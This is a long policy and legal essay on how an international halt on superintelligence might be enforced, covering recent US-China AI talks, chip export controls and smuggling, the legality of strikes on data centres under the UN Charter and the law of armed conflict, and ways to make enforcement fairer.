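American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons (Centrum.cz, *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*). The two governments' next agreement, reached at a summit in Beijing in May 2026, was to hold a new round of AI safety talks (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*).

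In September, before Xi visited Washington, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that each country alert the other to serious AI incidents. He kept chip export controls out of the discussion, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). The two governments held the talks as part of their trade negotiations, and China's commerce ministry called them the first AI dialogue under that arrangement (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

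By the end of the visit, both governments had announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts, which are almost identical except that the Americans wrote "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese wrote "AI". Despite the American wording, the dialogue is not about banning superintelligence.

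Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Shenzhen in November. Bessent said beforehand that he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, but he warned against "illusions" about their differences (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Three days before the meeting, the incident channel was still not working and officials were relying on direct contact, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

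By the American account, the main result of the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November was an understanding about military AI. Bessent said both presidents wanted humans involved in any military decision an AI makes, and didn't want AI to carry out major military actions autonomously (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government put this in a written statement after the talks. Xinhua quoted Xi only as saying the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance.

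In its account of the meeting, China also promised more cooperation on AI but gave no details. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations", but none that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". The presidents were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

None of these agreements limits the size of a training run, opens a data centre to inspectors or sets a penalty. Both countries could honour them all and still develop AI as fast as they liked. Bessent made the same point when he told CNBC that keeping humans in military decisions had nothing to do with competition. He also argued that American laboratories had to stay at the frontier to defend against "dangerous" Chinese models.

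The incident channel could still be useful. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche imagined AI agents from one country accidentally getting into sensitive systems in the other. Neither government would have a good way to show that it hadn't ordered an attack. A working channel might help in such a case, and later with suspected violations of a halt. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, says the channel's value will depend on what counts as an incident and who answers at each end. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told the newspaper that an arms-control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

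### A promise by six companies

The American government also has an AI agreement with its own industry. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Meta and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump called "morally binding". It describes four layers of controls and audits, but the companies say only that they "believe" each company "should" adopt them. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, written by someone who negotiated binding security agreements with companies for the US government, points out that nobody can break a promise worded this way. The signatories use the word "will" only when they promise to meet regularly and set standards.

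They have since become a little more specific. By 31 December the companies are to set up internal safety teams, hire outside auditors and announce timetables for controls on areas such as cyber and biological risks. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA*. Auditors who know these companies well could later be useful to a treaty. But the accord sets no limit on training, and no Chinese company has signed it.

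### What others have urged

Many people have asked for more than the governments have agreed to, but most have not asked for a halt. At the United Nations in September, Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing" of AI, and 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that it must stay under human control. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face told the Security Council that countries should cooperate, agree on standards for testing models and disclose incidents more fully. Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. In *Statement*, written for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, Aguirre (2026) welcomed the calls made at the UN but asked for something closer to a ban. He wants every country to halt work on the most dangerous abilities, especially AI that improves itself.

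Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote the proposal for mutual sabotage threats and is now Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay on 22 November opposing a "handover" of society to AI. It asked researchers to leave their "default path", which is different from asking governments for a treaty. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking companies to let them warn the public about risks without retaliation. Such protection would help inspectors, but the letter didn't call for a limit on training.

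Some American politicians do want a halt. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, shared Wang's essay and called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that her party won both chambers of Congress in the November midterm elections. That makes hearings and bills more likely. But the president negotiates treaties and two-thirds of the Senate must approve them, so a treaty would need the support of Trump or a successor and of many Republican senators.

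Public opinion is probably less of an obstacle in the United States than the president. In a poll of 2,000 American adults that the Future of Life Institute commissioned in autumn 2025, 64% said superhuman AI should never be developed or should wait until it is proven safe, while only 5% wanted fast, unregulated development. The institute has an interest in the result, and people who approve of a ban in a survey may feel differently about inspections, lost jobs or a confrontation with China.

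Chinese respondents seem more relaxed about AI than Americans. In a 2024 survey by the polling company Ipsos, 83% of them thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. The survey was conducted online, which in China tends to reach richer and more urban people, and the question was about products rather than superintelligence. The result is weak evidence about whether the Chinese public would support a treaty, and China's leadership would make the decision in any case.

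### Penalties for a country outside the agreement

If the United States and China both wanted a halt, they could put great pressure on almost any country that refused to join. Together with the governments that have influence over ASML, TSMC and the memory makers, they could block sales of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to that country, though it could keep using the chips it had until they wore out. Cloud companies could stop renting it computing power within hours, which would be the fastest penalty short of force. States could then restrict its trade and freeze its assets, which would hurt more people but affect its data centres less.

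The United States already restricts China's access to chips on its own. On 16 November 2026 it announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in data centres abroad. Exporters now need a licence to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, although companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt (HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*). Countries enforcing a halt could use the same kind of rule against a country that had not joined. They would need to, because a country that could not import chips would otherwise rent them abroad.

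A group of states that might enforce such a ban is also forming. In November the United States and nine partners, including Japan, South Korea, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, promised to work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology. The Netherlands and Taiwan, home to ASML and TSMC, did not sign, so the group doesn't cover the whole supply chain. Its members joined to protect the industry's growth and might not help to stop it. China's foreign ministry responded that it opposed "closed, exclusive groupings", though China would presumably object less to a group it belonged to.

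### Penalties for the United States or China

Punishing the United States or China would be much harder. Both can veto sanctions in the Security Council, so penalties against either would have to come from the other and from the supplier countries.

The United States has already used much of its leverage over China. The best Nvidia chip that China is allowed to buy is the H200, a second-tier model, and Chinese companies have ordered few of them while they develop their own. Because China isn't getting the best chips now, a threat to cut them off can't deter it. For the threat to work, the United States would have to relax its export controls when China signed, but every chip it sold would shorten China's breakout time. The United States could avoid this by offering inference-only chips, or access to data centres outside China that a supplier could switch off.

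The leverage will also shrink as China's chip industry grows. Bessent thinks that industry is "probably many years behind", though he has an interest in saying so. If he is right, supplier countries' threats would remain effective for some years, and a halt that began earlier would have their backing for longer.

China has different means of punishing the United States. It dominates the supply of rare earths, which many industries need, and shipments are still far below their level before the trade war escalated in 2025, according to HeadTopics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit*. It also banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, then suspended the ban until late November 2026 (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*). Such measures could badly damage the American economy over a year or two,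 but they would not stop a training run on chips that are already installed. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands could in theory refuse to supply the United States, but Taiwan and South Korea depend on it for their defence, and the Netherlands is a NATO ally.

The most likely penalty for cheating is that the other side resumes training. Rivals have usually enforced arms-control agreements this way, and it needs no vote or help from third countries. The threat would work well against a government that valued the halt for sparing it an expensive race. But if a government signed because it believed superintelligence would kill everyone, resuming training would make the outcome it feared more likely. Strong belief in the danger therefore gives a state less reason to cheat but also makes it less willing to punish cheating this way. Such a state would have to rely on economic pressure, sabotage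 or force.

A government weighs even a penalty it could bear against its other interests. American officials disagreed in the autumn over how tightly to restrict chip sales. When reporters asked Trump about this before the Shenzhen summit, he said, "I do not think you want to insult China just before you get there." American media reported that he had put off tougher limits. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures against the rule of 16 November while the Chinese government was trying to preserve a trade truce that runs until 10 January 2027. Both governments might treat a violation of a halt as far more serious than a dispute over chip sales. But if the evidence were ambiguous, each would be tempted to overlook a suspected violation to protect trade.

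### What chip smuggling shows

The record of American export controls gives some idea of how well a chip embargo would hold. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China during 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. In late 2026 Jensen Huang, the former head of Nvidia, admitted to the US Senate that smugglers had obtained certain Nvidia chips, according to a headline in Folha de Pernambuco.

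If the central estimate is right, smugglers moved more chips in a single year than the roughly 100,000 that Fithian gives as a minimum for training GPT-6 Astra. The smuggled chips were older and mostly went to many buyers, so a government would have had to gather them first. An embargo that keeps most chips out of a country may therefore still let in enough for one dangerous project, especially as the number needed falls.

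A halt could prevent smuggling better than the present American controls do. Smugglers now buy from an enormous legal trade in which chips pass through several dealers and countries, and nobody has to account for them after the sale. Under a halt, inspectors would track every new chip and would notice a missing one at the next count. China might also help more than it does now, when it regards the American controls as illegitimate and has little reason to enforce them. If it had signed a halt and wanted it to last, its police and customs officers could stop much of the smuggling. If it only pretended to want the halt, inspectors would have the same difficulty American officials have now, but with better records.

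## Who could lawfully authorise force, and whose consent is needed

If embargoes and other penalties failed, the states enforcing a halt would have to decide whether to use force, and whether they had any right to. The main rules are in the United Nations Charter of 1945, which nearly every state has joined. Article 2(4) forbids members to threaten or use force against another state's territory or independence. In the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, the American law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen count only three exceptions:

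- The state where the force takes place consents to it.
- The Security Council authorises it under Chapter VII of the Charter.
- A state defends itself or an ally against an armed attack, as Article 51 allows.

Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, the Security Council must first find a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It can then order sanctions, and it can authorise force if it thinks sanctions have failed or would fail. Every UN member has agreed to carry out the Council's decisions. A decision needs nine of the fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members can veto it.

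Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Lawyers disagree about whether a state must wait until it is attacked. *Charter of the United Nations 1945*, a chapter in a book on self-defence, concludes from the drafting history that governments meant to keep the right they already had. Many lawyers think this older right lets a state forestall an attack that is about to begin. They usually cite the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces destroyed in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the US Secretary of State, later wrote that the need for self-defence had to be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

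The Czech law firm ARROWS calls an attack that meets this test pre-emptive and an attack on a more distant danger preventive. It finds no valid basis in the Charter for preventive war.

### A forbidden training run in a country that never signed

Suppose a country outside the agreement lets a company train a model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, five times the limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues. The company uses a commercial data centre that also serves banks and hospitals, and nobody there plans to attack anyone.

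Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that hasn't consented to it, so a country that never agreed to a limit on AI training would not breach the treaty by exceeding it. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice (ICJ) applied the same idea to weapons, holding that no rule limits a sovereign state's armaments unless that state has accepted it. Lubin (2025), in *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum*, argues more generally that international law leaves the development of disruptive military technology largely to defence contractors and military commanders.

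The country is still bound by other rules, including the duty not to knowingly let people use its territory to cause serious harm abroad. In the *Trail Smelter* arbitration, which ended in 1941, Canada had to pay for damage that a smelter's fumes had done to American farms. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that human rights law already obliges states to take precautions against AI that could kill large numbers of people. These arguments could support a lawsuit or diplomatic pressure, but they don't make an air strike lawful. The *Trail Smelter* tribunal also required clear and convincing evidence of injury, which nobody can yet provide for superintelligence because it doesn't exist.

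Some governments claim a right to use force against a private group abroad if its host state is "unwilling or unable" to stop it. Terranova (2023), in *Protecting State Sovereignty in the Age of Emerging Technologies*, calls this doctrine controversial. It applies only after the group has carried out an armed attack, which a company training a model has not done.

The Security Council offers the clearest lawful route. It can find a threat to the peace even when nobody has attacked anyone, as it did over the Ebola epidemic in 2014. In 2004 it used Chapter VII to order all states to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists, including states that had never signed the relevant treaties. It could impose a compute limit the same way. The country in the example would then have to obey as a UN member, whether or not it had signed the halt.

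The Security Council could not authorise force if the violator were a permanent member or were protected by one. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from some votes on peaceful settlement, but not from votes under Chapter VII, so the United States or China could veto action against itself. If the Council were deadlocked, the General Assembly could recommend measures by a two-thirds majority, but its recommendations aren't binding, and lawyers doubt that they can legalise an otherwise unlawful attack.

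If the United States and China both supported a halt, a mandate against a smaller state would be more likely. Russia, Britain and France could each still block that mandate.

### Article XII, premise by premise

Article XII of the draft would let a single member bomb the example's data centre without a vote. Scher and colleagues justify this as self-defence, arguing that a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten every member, that Article 51 of the UN Charter lets states defend themselves, and that the danger could grow so fast that they have to act first.

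The claim about danger concerns superintelligence, but the model in the example would need only about a quarter of the computation used for GPT-4. To address this gap, the draft requires "credible evidence" of activities aimed at superintelligence. An attacker would need evidence of that aim beyond the breach of the limit, such as the company's plans or signs that the training run was a step towards a much larger one.

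The appeal to Article 51 is the weakest part of the argument, because a threat to a state isn't the same as an armed attack on it. States have long built weapons that frightened their neighbours, and this has not counted as an attack in law. Corn and Jensen considered Chinese AI development in general and found it "extremely unlikely" to amount to an imminent armed attack on the United States. They were not writing about superintelligence, but the difficulty remains even if superintelligence is as dangerous as MIRI believes, because a company could lose control of its model by accident and kill people without any state having decided to attack them.

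Nobody knows when a training run might become catastrophic, so it is hard to justify acting first under Webster's test, which requires an imminent threat. Article XII avoids this problem by letting a member act if someone "imminently intends" to begin forbidden activities, even if the harm is years away.

Some governments read imminence more broadly. Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, proposed in 2012 that states should also consider how likely and how large an attack would be, and whether they would have a later chance to prevent it. The British government endorsed this approach in 2017. It supports Article XII because the harm might be enormous and a finished model is easy to copy and hide. But it still assumes that somebody is planning an attack.

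In a 1997 dispute over dams on the Danube, the International Court of Justice accepted that a distant peril can count as imminent if it is certain and inevitable. That case was about breaking a treaty in an emergency, not about using force, and few AI researchers would call extinction certain.

The time available also weakens the case for Article XII. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s would need 19 months for a training run the size of Grok 4's, and a government with months to act can deliberate and try other means. A strike would come closest to meeting Webster's test during a fast breakout on a million chips. Only a very large AI power could attempt such a breakout, and that state would probably have nuclear weapons.

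Article XII has a better legal basis when its target has signed the agreement. Members would promise not to treat a measured protective action as aggression, which resembles consent given in advance. The African Union's founding treaty similarly lets the Union intervene in a member state to stop genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity. But an assembly of all the members makes that decision, whereas Article XII leaves it to the attacker. A government could also withdraw its consent before an attack, and lawyers would dispute whether it was allowed to.

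Even a public warning that members will bomb outsiders' data centres would be hard to defend legally, because Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids threats of force as well as its use. The ICJ considers a threat unlawful if carrying it out would be unlawful. The threats of physical attack in the proposal for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction would be hard to defend for the same reason.

Cyber sabotage is easier to justify than bombing. Corn and Jensen think that corrupting a rival's training data would probably not count as force. It might still break the rule against intervention, which forbids one state from coercing another on matters the other is entitled to decide for itself. They say that whether it does depends on the operation's purpose. Sabotage meant to make a country obey a treaty it had rejected would look very much like coercion.

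Scher and colleagues also cite the UN sanctions on Iran, Stuxnet, the June 2025 strikes on Iran and the 1998 bombing of Iraq as precedents. The Security Council mandated the sanctions. The United States and Britain claimed that earlier resolutions authorised the bombing of Iraq, but Russia and China denied that they did. No government has publicly defended Stuxnet as lawful. These cases show that powerful states sometimes act against weapons programmes, but they don't establish a general right to do so.

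### Osirak, Syria and Iran

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor that Iraq was building near Baghdad. Israel claimed self-defence because it believed Iraq would use the reactor to make bombs. Twelve days later, UN Security Council *Resolution 487* condemned the attack as a "clear violation" of the Charter. It noted that Iraq had joined the NPT and accepted inspections, while Israel had done neither, and called the attack a serious threat to the whole inspection system. It also affirmed the right of all states, "especially the developing countries", to develop nuclear technology for peaceful purposes. All fifteen Council members, including the United States, voted in favour.

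The Council imposed no sanctions on Israel. It said Iraq was entitled to redress but did nothing to secure any. Iraq lost the reactor but put more money and people into its secret enrichment programme. Some historians think the attack strengthened Saddam Hussein's determination to build a bomb.

Israel's attack on Syria in September 2007 drew a very different response. Israeli aircraft destroyed a building in the desert that the IAEA later judged was very likely a reactor. Syria denied that it was a reactor, cleared the site and protested mainly about the violation of its airspace. Israel did not admit the attack until 2018. Few governments condemned it, and the Security Council passed no resolution. As far as is publicly known, Syria never rebuilt the reactor. The muted reaction suggests that many governments were glad to see the reactor gone, but it is poor evidence of a new legal rule,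 because Israel had claimed no right that other states could accept or reject.

By 2025 governments openly disagreed about whether bombing nuclear sites was lawful. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June, and the United States joined nine days later. Washington told the Security Council that it had acted in collective self-defence with Israel. The G7 countries affirmed Israel's right to defend itself, while Russia, China and many Muslim-majority states condemned the attacks as violations of the UN Charter. The Council reached no common judgement, and the United States would have vetoed a condemnation anyway.

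The June 2025 attacks severely damaged Iran's enrichment plants. An early American intelligence assessment estimated that they had delayed the nuclear programme by only a few months, and the Pentagon later estimated one to two years. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, whose inspectors could no longer verify where its highly enriched uranium was. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026. The Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint* argues that earlier American governments had at least tried to fit preventive attacks into a legal doctrine, however contested.

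States that bomb weapons programmes now seem to face less condemnation than Israel did in 1981, at least if they are powerful or have powerful allies. This makes it more plausible that states would act as Article XII describes, but it doesn't make the article lawful. It also gives weak states good reason to fear the article.

A strike on a data centre might delay a small country for longer than the 2025 strikes delayed Iran. Iran can make its own centrifuges, but very few countries could replace advanced chips under an embargo. However, the company could keep copies of the half-trained model elsewhere, and the attack might persuade the government to continue in secret.

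### Civilians who depend on the data centre

The law of armed conflict protects civilians during a war, even if the side that started it had a good reason. It allows attacks only on military objectives, meaning things that contribute effectively to military action and whose destruction offers a definite military advantage. Iran's drone attacks on two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates on 1 March 2026 raised the question of when a data centre qualifies. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* concludes that a data centre qualifies if armed forces use it, or plan to use it, to process intelligence or run military AI. A past training run is not enough, and if in doubt, the attacker should assume the building is civilian.

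The company in the example would probably count as civilian, since its model plays no part in any fighting. Its data centre might therefore be an unlawful target even if the attacker had a valid claim of self-defence. Supporters of Article XII could compare the site to an arms factory, which armies may lawfully attack. That comparison works if the model is meant as a weapon, but not if the danger is an accident. It would be easier to justify attacking the military data centres that governments want to exempt from a halt.

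Armies often share commercial data centres with civilians. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, an international lawyer, told The Intercept (2026) that under the dominant view, military use can make the entire building a military objective. According to Just Security, the United States and Israel leave out the building's civilian parts when they weigh civilian harm against military advantage, while the International Committee of the Red Cross insists on counting them. Under either view, an attacker has to consider deaths and injuries outside the building, such as those that could result if an outage cuts off a hospital's records.

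Such losses can spread widely. After the attacks in the Emirates, people could not use banking and food-delivery apps, and services were still disrupted on 11 March. A fire at one data centre in Strasbourg in 2021 took more than 3.6 million web pages offline, according to Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026). Staff are also at risk. Civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities, and *Clouds of war*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), raises the question of whether engineers at a data centre used by both soldiers and civilians might be doing so.

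Under Article XII, members would limit civilian harm "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". The law of war is stricter and forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm would be excessive, even if the mission requires it. Any sufficiently frightening prediction would justify any number of deaths if the law accepted that no harm is excessive compared with extinction, as people who expect extinction may feel.

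An attacker could reduce the harm by cutting the power or disabling the chips remotely. It could also warn customers to move their data, but this would give the company time to copy the model. The draft agreement would encourage member states to keep AI chips apart from other computers, so that fewer people depended on each site, but this would not apply to countries outside the agreement.

### What could give the enforcers authority

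People sometimes think an unlawful use of force is justified. NATO bombed Yugoslavia in 1999 without a Security Council mandate. An independent commission called the bombing "illegal but legitimate" because diplomacy had failed and Serbian forces were persecuting civilians in Kosovo. Supporters of a halt might say the same about a strike on a dangerous data centre, but they would have to explain what gave the attackers authority over people who had never agreed to obey them.

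Consent is the simplest basis for enforcement, because a state that freely signs the agreement has accepted its penalties. But by MIRI's account, the United States and China would draw in reluctant countries through their influence and, where necessary, economic sanctions. A signature obtained under such pressure is weaker evidence of consent, and a country that refuses to sign has not consented.

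The enforcers might instead appeal to fair procedure. People can accept a decision they dislike if they had a hearing, received reasons and could appeal to an impartial judge. Under Article XII, the state that suspects a violation also judges it and enforces its own judgment, and the Executive Council reviews the action only afterwards. The earlier treaty's *Article XII*, on the website for the book If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, also required the Council to report each review to a conference of all the members. The November 2025 draft drops that requirement.

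Another possible ground is shared benefit. If a halt makes everyone safer, a country that goes on training benefits from the restraint of others, and they can fairly ask it to stop too. But the country may sincerely believe that the halt does it more harm than good. The argument is also less convincing when those making it already have the best models.

Preventing harm can justify force without the consent of those it is used against, as when police stop a drunk driver who never agreed to the traffic laws. This is the strongest ground for enforcing a halt, provided the danger is real. It is also the easiest to abuse, because states would be acting on a disputed forecast and not on a measurement like a driver's blood alcohol.

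### Two powers and everyone else

The draft would give the final say to the United States and China, which have about a fifth of the world's people. Other members could not vote on the rules, though they could attend some of the Executive Council's discussions by invitation and a review conference every three years. The Security Council is also unequal, but it includes ten elected states, and states accepted the veto when they joined the United Nations.

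Taiwan could be an awkward case because the chip supply depends on its factories and China, which claims the island, would be one of the two states in charge. Taiwan couldn't join as an ordinary member because most governments don't recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest that it could declare itself bound by the agreement and admit inspectors, as it already does for its nuclear facilities under an arrangement with the United States and the IAEA. China would then have a veto over the rules for Taiwan's most important industry, while Taiwan would have none.

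The NPT is the best-known unequal bargain of this kind. It lets only the five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 keep nuclear weapons. In return, Article IV protects the others' right to peaceful nuclear energy, and Article VI obliges every member to negotiate in good faith on nuclear disarmament.

Article VI has no deadline, no target and no penalty. More than half a century after the treaty took effect, the five still have their weapons. India never joined the treaty, which it calls discriminatory. Many non-nuclear states have shown their impatience by signing a separate treaty, in force since 2021, that bans nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has signed it.

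An AI halt would be fairer than the NPT in one important way, because the same training limit would apply to every country, including the United States and China. A military exemption could easily remove that advantage. Countries would also start from very unequal positions, since the United States would keep most of the world's AI computing power, and American and Chinese companies would keep the best models. A country with no AI industry would give up its chance to build one. If it refused to join, it would also lose the right to operate dangerous AI chips under *Article I* of the treaty on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Such countries could cite Resolution 487 in their favour, since it affirmed their right to technological as well as nuclear development.

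In June 2026 the US government barred non-Americans from using Fable, one of Anthropic's most capable models, and Anthropic decided that it could comply only by withdrawing the model from everyone. Mint's *America should not imprison frontier AI* took the government's actions that month as a clear message that Americans' access came first. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, reported that the order kept two models offline worldwide for 18 days. The government's letter gave no specific details of its security concern, according to an Anthropic statement quoted in War on the Rocks. A country deciding whether to join a halt would want better protection against losing access to American AI so easily.

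### Researchers and citizens under a halt

A halt would also bind people who had no vote on it. The draft's research ban would apply even to work done with pencil and paper. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff and that about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. Governments could track changes in these people's jobs, and an official from their own country might sit in on the interviews the draft allows. In a footnote, Scher and colleagues suggest that states might treat a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

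American law has precedents for some of this. Since 1946 the government has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even outside government. In 1979 it tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether the rule violated freedom of speech. The government can also order inventors to keep patent applications secret, and until 1996 it regulated encryption exports as weapons exports.

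The history of controls on encryption should worry supporters of a ban on AI research. Encryption was useful to spies and criminals, but it also became essential to online banking and shopping, and the controls held back legitimate business. AI research has even more uses. Biologists set a gentler precedent at the 1975 Asilomar conference in California, where they agreed on voluntary limits for risky genetic experiments. Voluntary limits restrict freedom less, but they can't stop a determined company or government.

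Two critics of state control over AI raise problems that would also apply to a halt. Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI plan, thinks a licensing agency for AI would concentrate too much power and attract political pressure (*No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*). A fixed limit on FLOP leaves officials less discretion than a licence, but the draft would also have them approve medium-sized training runs and decide which research to ban. Leicht, in *Locked Down*, considers more state control of frontier AI inevitable but warns against leaving it to intelligence agencies or "capricious political appointees".

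The burden could also grow if better methods let people train dangerous models on home computers. Scher and colleagues say monitoring home computers would not be morally desirable, which is one reason they give for restricting research early. A small loss of freedom for specialists might prevent a much larger one for everyone else. Their argument depends on the research restrictions working, which is uncertain.

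### Risk without consent

Supporters of a halt can reasonably reply that unrestricted AI development doesn't have people's consent either. A farmer in Kenya has no more say over a laboratory in California than over a council in Washington and Beijing. If there is a 10% chance that superintelligence would kill everyone, the companies building it are putting eight billion people at risk, hardly any of whom have agreed to it.

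The Statement on Superintelligence calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and "strong public buy-in". *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) reports that some 68,000 people had signed the statement by late 2025.

Nobody could build a risky technology if every person had to consent to it, or enforce a ban if every state had to consent. Some people will therefore live with a decision they rejected whether AI is restricted or left alone, so leaving it alone is not a neutral choice. It seems reasonable to ask more of those who want to take an irreversible risk than of those who want to wait, but waiting also means more deaths if AI would have cured diseases.

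However, the reply supports a limit more strongly than it supports any particular enforcer. Even if people have a right not to be endangered by a laboratory, it does not follow that every government has a right to bomb it. A strike can also endanger people who never agreed to it, especially if it starts a war between nuclear powers, so anyone who objects to companies risking other people's lives should hold the states that want to stop them to the same standard.

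### Ways to make enforcement fairer

| Remedy | What it would improve | Its main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security Council mandate | Makes force lawful, even against a state that never signed | Any permanent member can veto it |
| Wider voting | Gives other members a say | Slower decisions, and the United States and China may refuse to be outvoted |
| Benefit sharing | Gives states without AI industries a reason to join | Richer states may promise more than they deliver |
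| Sunset clauses | Force governments to justify their powers again | States may prepare to race as the date approaches |
| Judicial review | Protects states and individuals against errors and abuse | Courts need secret evidence and can't easily restrain a great power |

A Security Council mandate is the only remedy in the table that would settle whether force against a country outside the agreement is lawful. Members of the agreement could promise not to bomb such a country without a mandate, except in response to an actual or truly imminent attack. If the violator were a small state with a few thousand chips, the Council would usually have weeks or months to decide. The exception would matter in a much faster breakout, where waiting for a vote might be dangerous. The promise would make enforcement against smaller countries fairer, but still unequal, because the United States and China would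 remain out of the Council's reach.

Wider voting could give members without a veto some protection against abuse. For example, a protective action might need the agreement of the United States, China and two-thirds of an elected council. Either power could still block an action, but the two could no longer order an attack by themselves. They might accept this rule more readily for attacks on third countries than for inspections of their own data centres.

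An agreement to share the benefits of AI needs to specify amounts, as Article VI of the NPT shows. Suppose the agreement reserved 1% of the world's 20 million frontier AI chips for people in countries without large data centres. If each chip matched an H100 and ran existing models at the speeds assumed earlier, the reserved chips could produce about 3,000 words a day for each of four billion people. The countries with the chips would give up little. But the countries without them would gain no control unless they could also stop a supplier from cutting them off, as the United States did to foreign users in June 2026.

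The draft has no expiry date. Adding one to the whole halt would be risky, because a government that expected the limit to lapse in a year would have a strong incentive to stockpile chips and recruit researchers in advance. Expiry dates would make more sense for the powers to ban research and question researchers. Legislatures would then have to renew those powers every few years, while the training limit stayed in force.

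Judicial review would be most useful to individuals and companies. A national court could hear classified evidence in private and decide whether officials had good reason to ban a project or watch a researcher. Disputes between states are harder to bring to court, because the ICJ can hear a case only if both sides have accepted its authority. The agreement could require members to accept that authority for disputes over protective actions. The court would probably rule long after a strike, but it could order compensation, which the Security Council said Iraq was due in Resolution 487.
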